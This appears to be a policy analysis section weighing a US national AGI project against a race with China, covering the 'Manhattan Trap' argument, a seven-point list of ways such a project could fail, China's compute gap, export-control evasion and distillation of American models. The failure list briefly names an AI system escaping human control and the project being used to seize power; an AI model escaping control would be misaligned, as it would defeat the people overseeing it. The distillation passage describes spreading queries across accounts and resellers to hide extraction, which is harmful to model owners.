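People who want to race to build superintelligence generally believe that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and will act on it. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman accept both beliefs and argue that these same beliefs defeat the case for a race.

The more decisive a technology would be, the more dangerous it would be to race for it. A rival that expected a decisive defeat would have a strong reason to attack before the project finished. A technology powerful enough to defeat another great power might also be too powerful for its makers to control, especially if they had cut safety work to save time. If they did control it, whoever ran the project could become too powerful for courts, elections or Congress to restrain. Katzke and Futerman think both countries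 would do better to cooperate, as long as each could trust the other to do the same.

This argument is strong against anyone who firmly holds both beliefs, but weaker against someone who thinks AGI would be very useful without being decisive, as Chessen and Martell seem to when they stress using the technology widely. That person could still support a national project, but would find it harder to justify emergency spending and a forced merger.

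An agreement with China, the alternative to a race, would be hard to trust. Harris and Harris reported in 2025 that none of the national security professionals they spoke to took cooperation with China seriously. They thought it would need technical ways to verify compliance, such as tamper-proof monitoring built into chips, and that these were years away. Both a race and an agreement may depend on hardware that doesn't exist yet.

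### Seven ways to fail

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists seven things that a US project racing for control of advanced AI would have to do:

- keep its lead over other countries
- keep advanced AI capabilities away from terrorists
- avoid a war
- keep making progress if it ran into limits in hardware or software
- avoid building an AI system that escaped human control
- turn its better AI into a decisive advantage over everyone else
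- prevent anyone from using the project to seize power

Barnett and Scher, who wrote the list, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to frontier AI development, so they had a reason to emphasise the difficulties. The list is still useful because success on six points wouldn't make up for failure on the seventh. If a project had a 90% chance of managing each one, and the chances were independent, it would have a 48% chance of managing all seven.

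The chances aren't really independent, and some of the goals conflict. A project that hurried to keep its lead would have less time to make its systems safe. Strict security might prevent theft but slow the research, and secrecy would make it harder for Congress or the press to notice an abuse of power. Some of the items also go well beyond building AGI. A government that only wanted access to the best models wouldn't need a decisive advantage over every other country.

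### Could China answer with its own project?

China's greatest weakness is computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the country's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch treats Colossus 2 as the world's largest site by computing capacity. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and Huawei's best chips use more energy for the same work.

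A gap of about 14 times equals a little under two years of growth, if computing power for frontier AI keeps rising four- to fivefold a year. This compares only two sites. China could combine several, and its government could probably take chips from other users more easily than the US government could. But pooling would be a one-time gain, as it would be in the United States.

American export controls are a major cause of the shortage. The chief executive of DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, has called them the main limit on Chinese progress, according to Harris and Harris. Chinese buyers have partly avoided the controls through subsidiaries and shell companies, and Chinese laboratories have used Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. A rule that took effect in November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese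 companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to these data centres completely.

Huawei's chips may gradually fill the gap. According to TechNode, DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's chips already handle substantial live traffic for one of its models. This is only modest evidence that China could do without Nvidia, because serving customers is easier than training a frontier model.

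Chinese companies have stayed closer to the frontier than one would expect from their chips alone, partly through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In September 2026, three American security agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) jointly warned that six Chinese firms had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The firms allegedly spread their requests across many accounts and used networks of resellers to hide the requests' origin. The agencies call this extraction the core of the companies' AI strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew about it.

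Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor among several. It also works best for catching up, because a stronger model has to exist first.

SL5 wouldn't prevent distillation, since someone copying a model only needs to ask it questions. A secret government laboratory could avoid the problem by refusing to sell access to its models, but it would give up the revenue that helps companies pay for their chips. A contracting programme would remain exposed to distillation as long as the companies sold access to their models.

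The evidence that China already has a state AGI programme is weak. Harris and Harris cite a January 2025 announcement of 1 trillion yuan for AI infrastructure, which they value at $275 billion after adjusting for China's lower prices, twice its value at market exchange rates. But the announcement came from the state-owned Bank of China, which was offering finance to companies across the AI industry over five years. That averages about $27 billion a year at market exchange rates. Adjusting for China's lower prices also overstates how many imported chips the money could buy.

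Harris and Harris also cite reports that DeepSeek took some employees' passports and that provincial officials screened potential investors. The reports suggest that the state values DeepSeek and wants to protect its secrets, but they don't show that the state directs its research. A government can guard an important company without asking it to build AGI.

China's main public AI policy, the AI Plus plan of August 2025, is mostly about using AI across industry, science and public services. Chinese developers also compete with each other and publish the weights of many of their models, which would be odd in a unified secret project. China could still have a classified programme, but a large one would need chips that these developers are already short of.

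China could start a national project quickly if its leaders decided that AGI was decisive. It has capable engineers, ample electricity and a government that faces fewer legal obstacles than the American one in directing companies. An announced American programme would give China's leaders a much stronger reason to start than they have had so far. China would probably start behind, but it could close much of the gap by stealing the weights of one American model.
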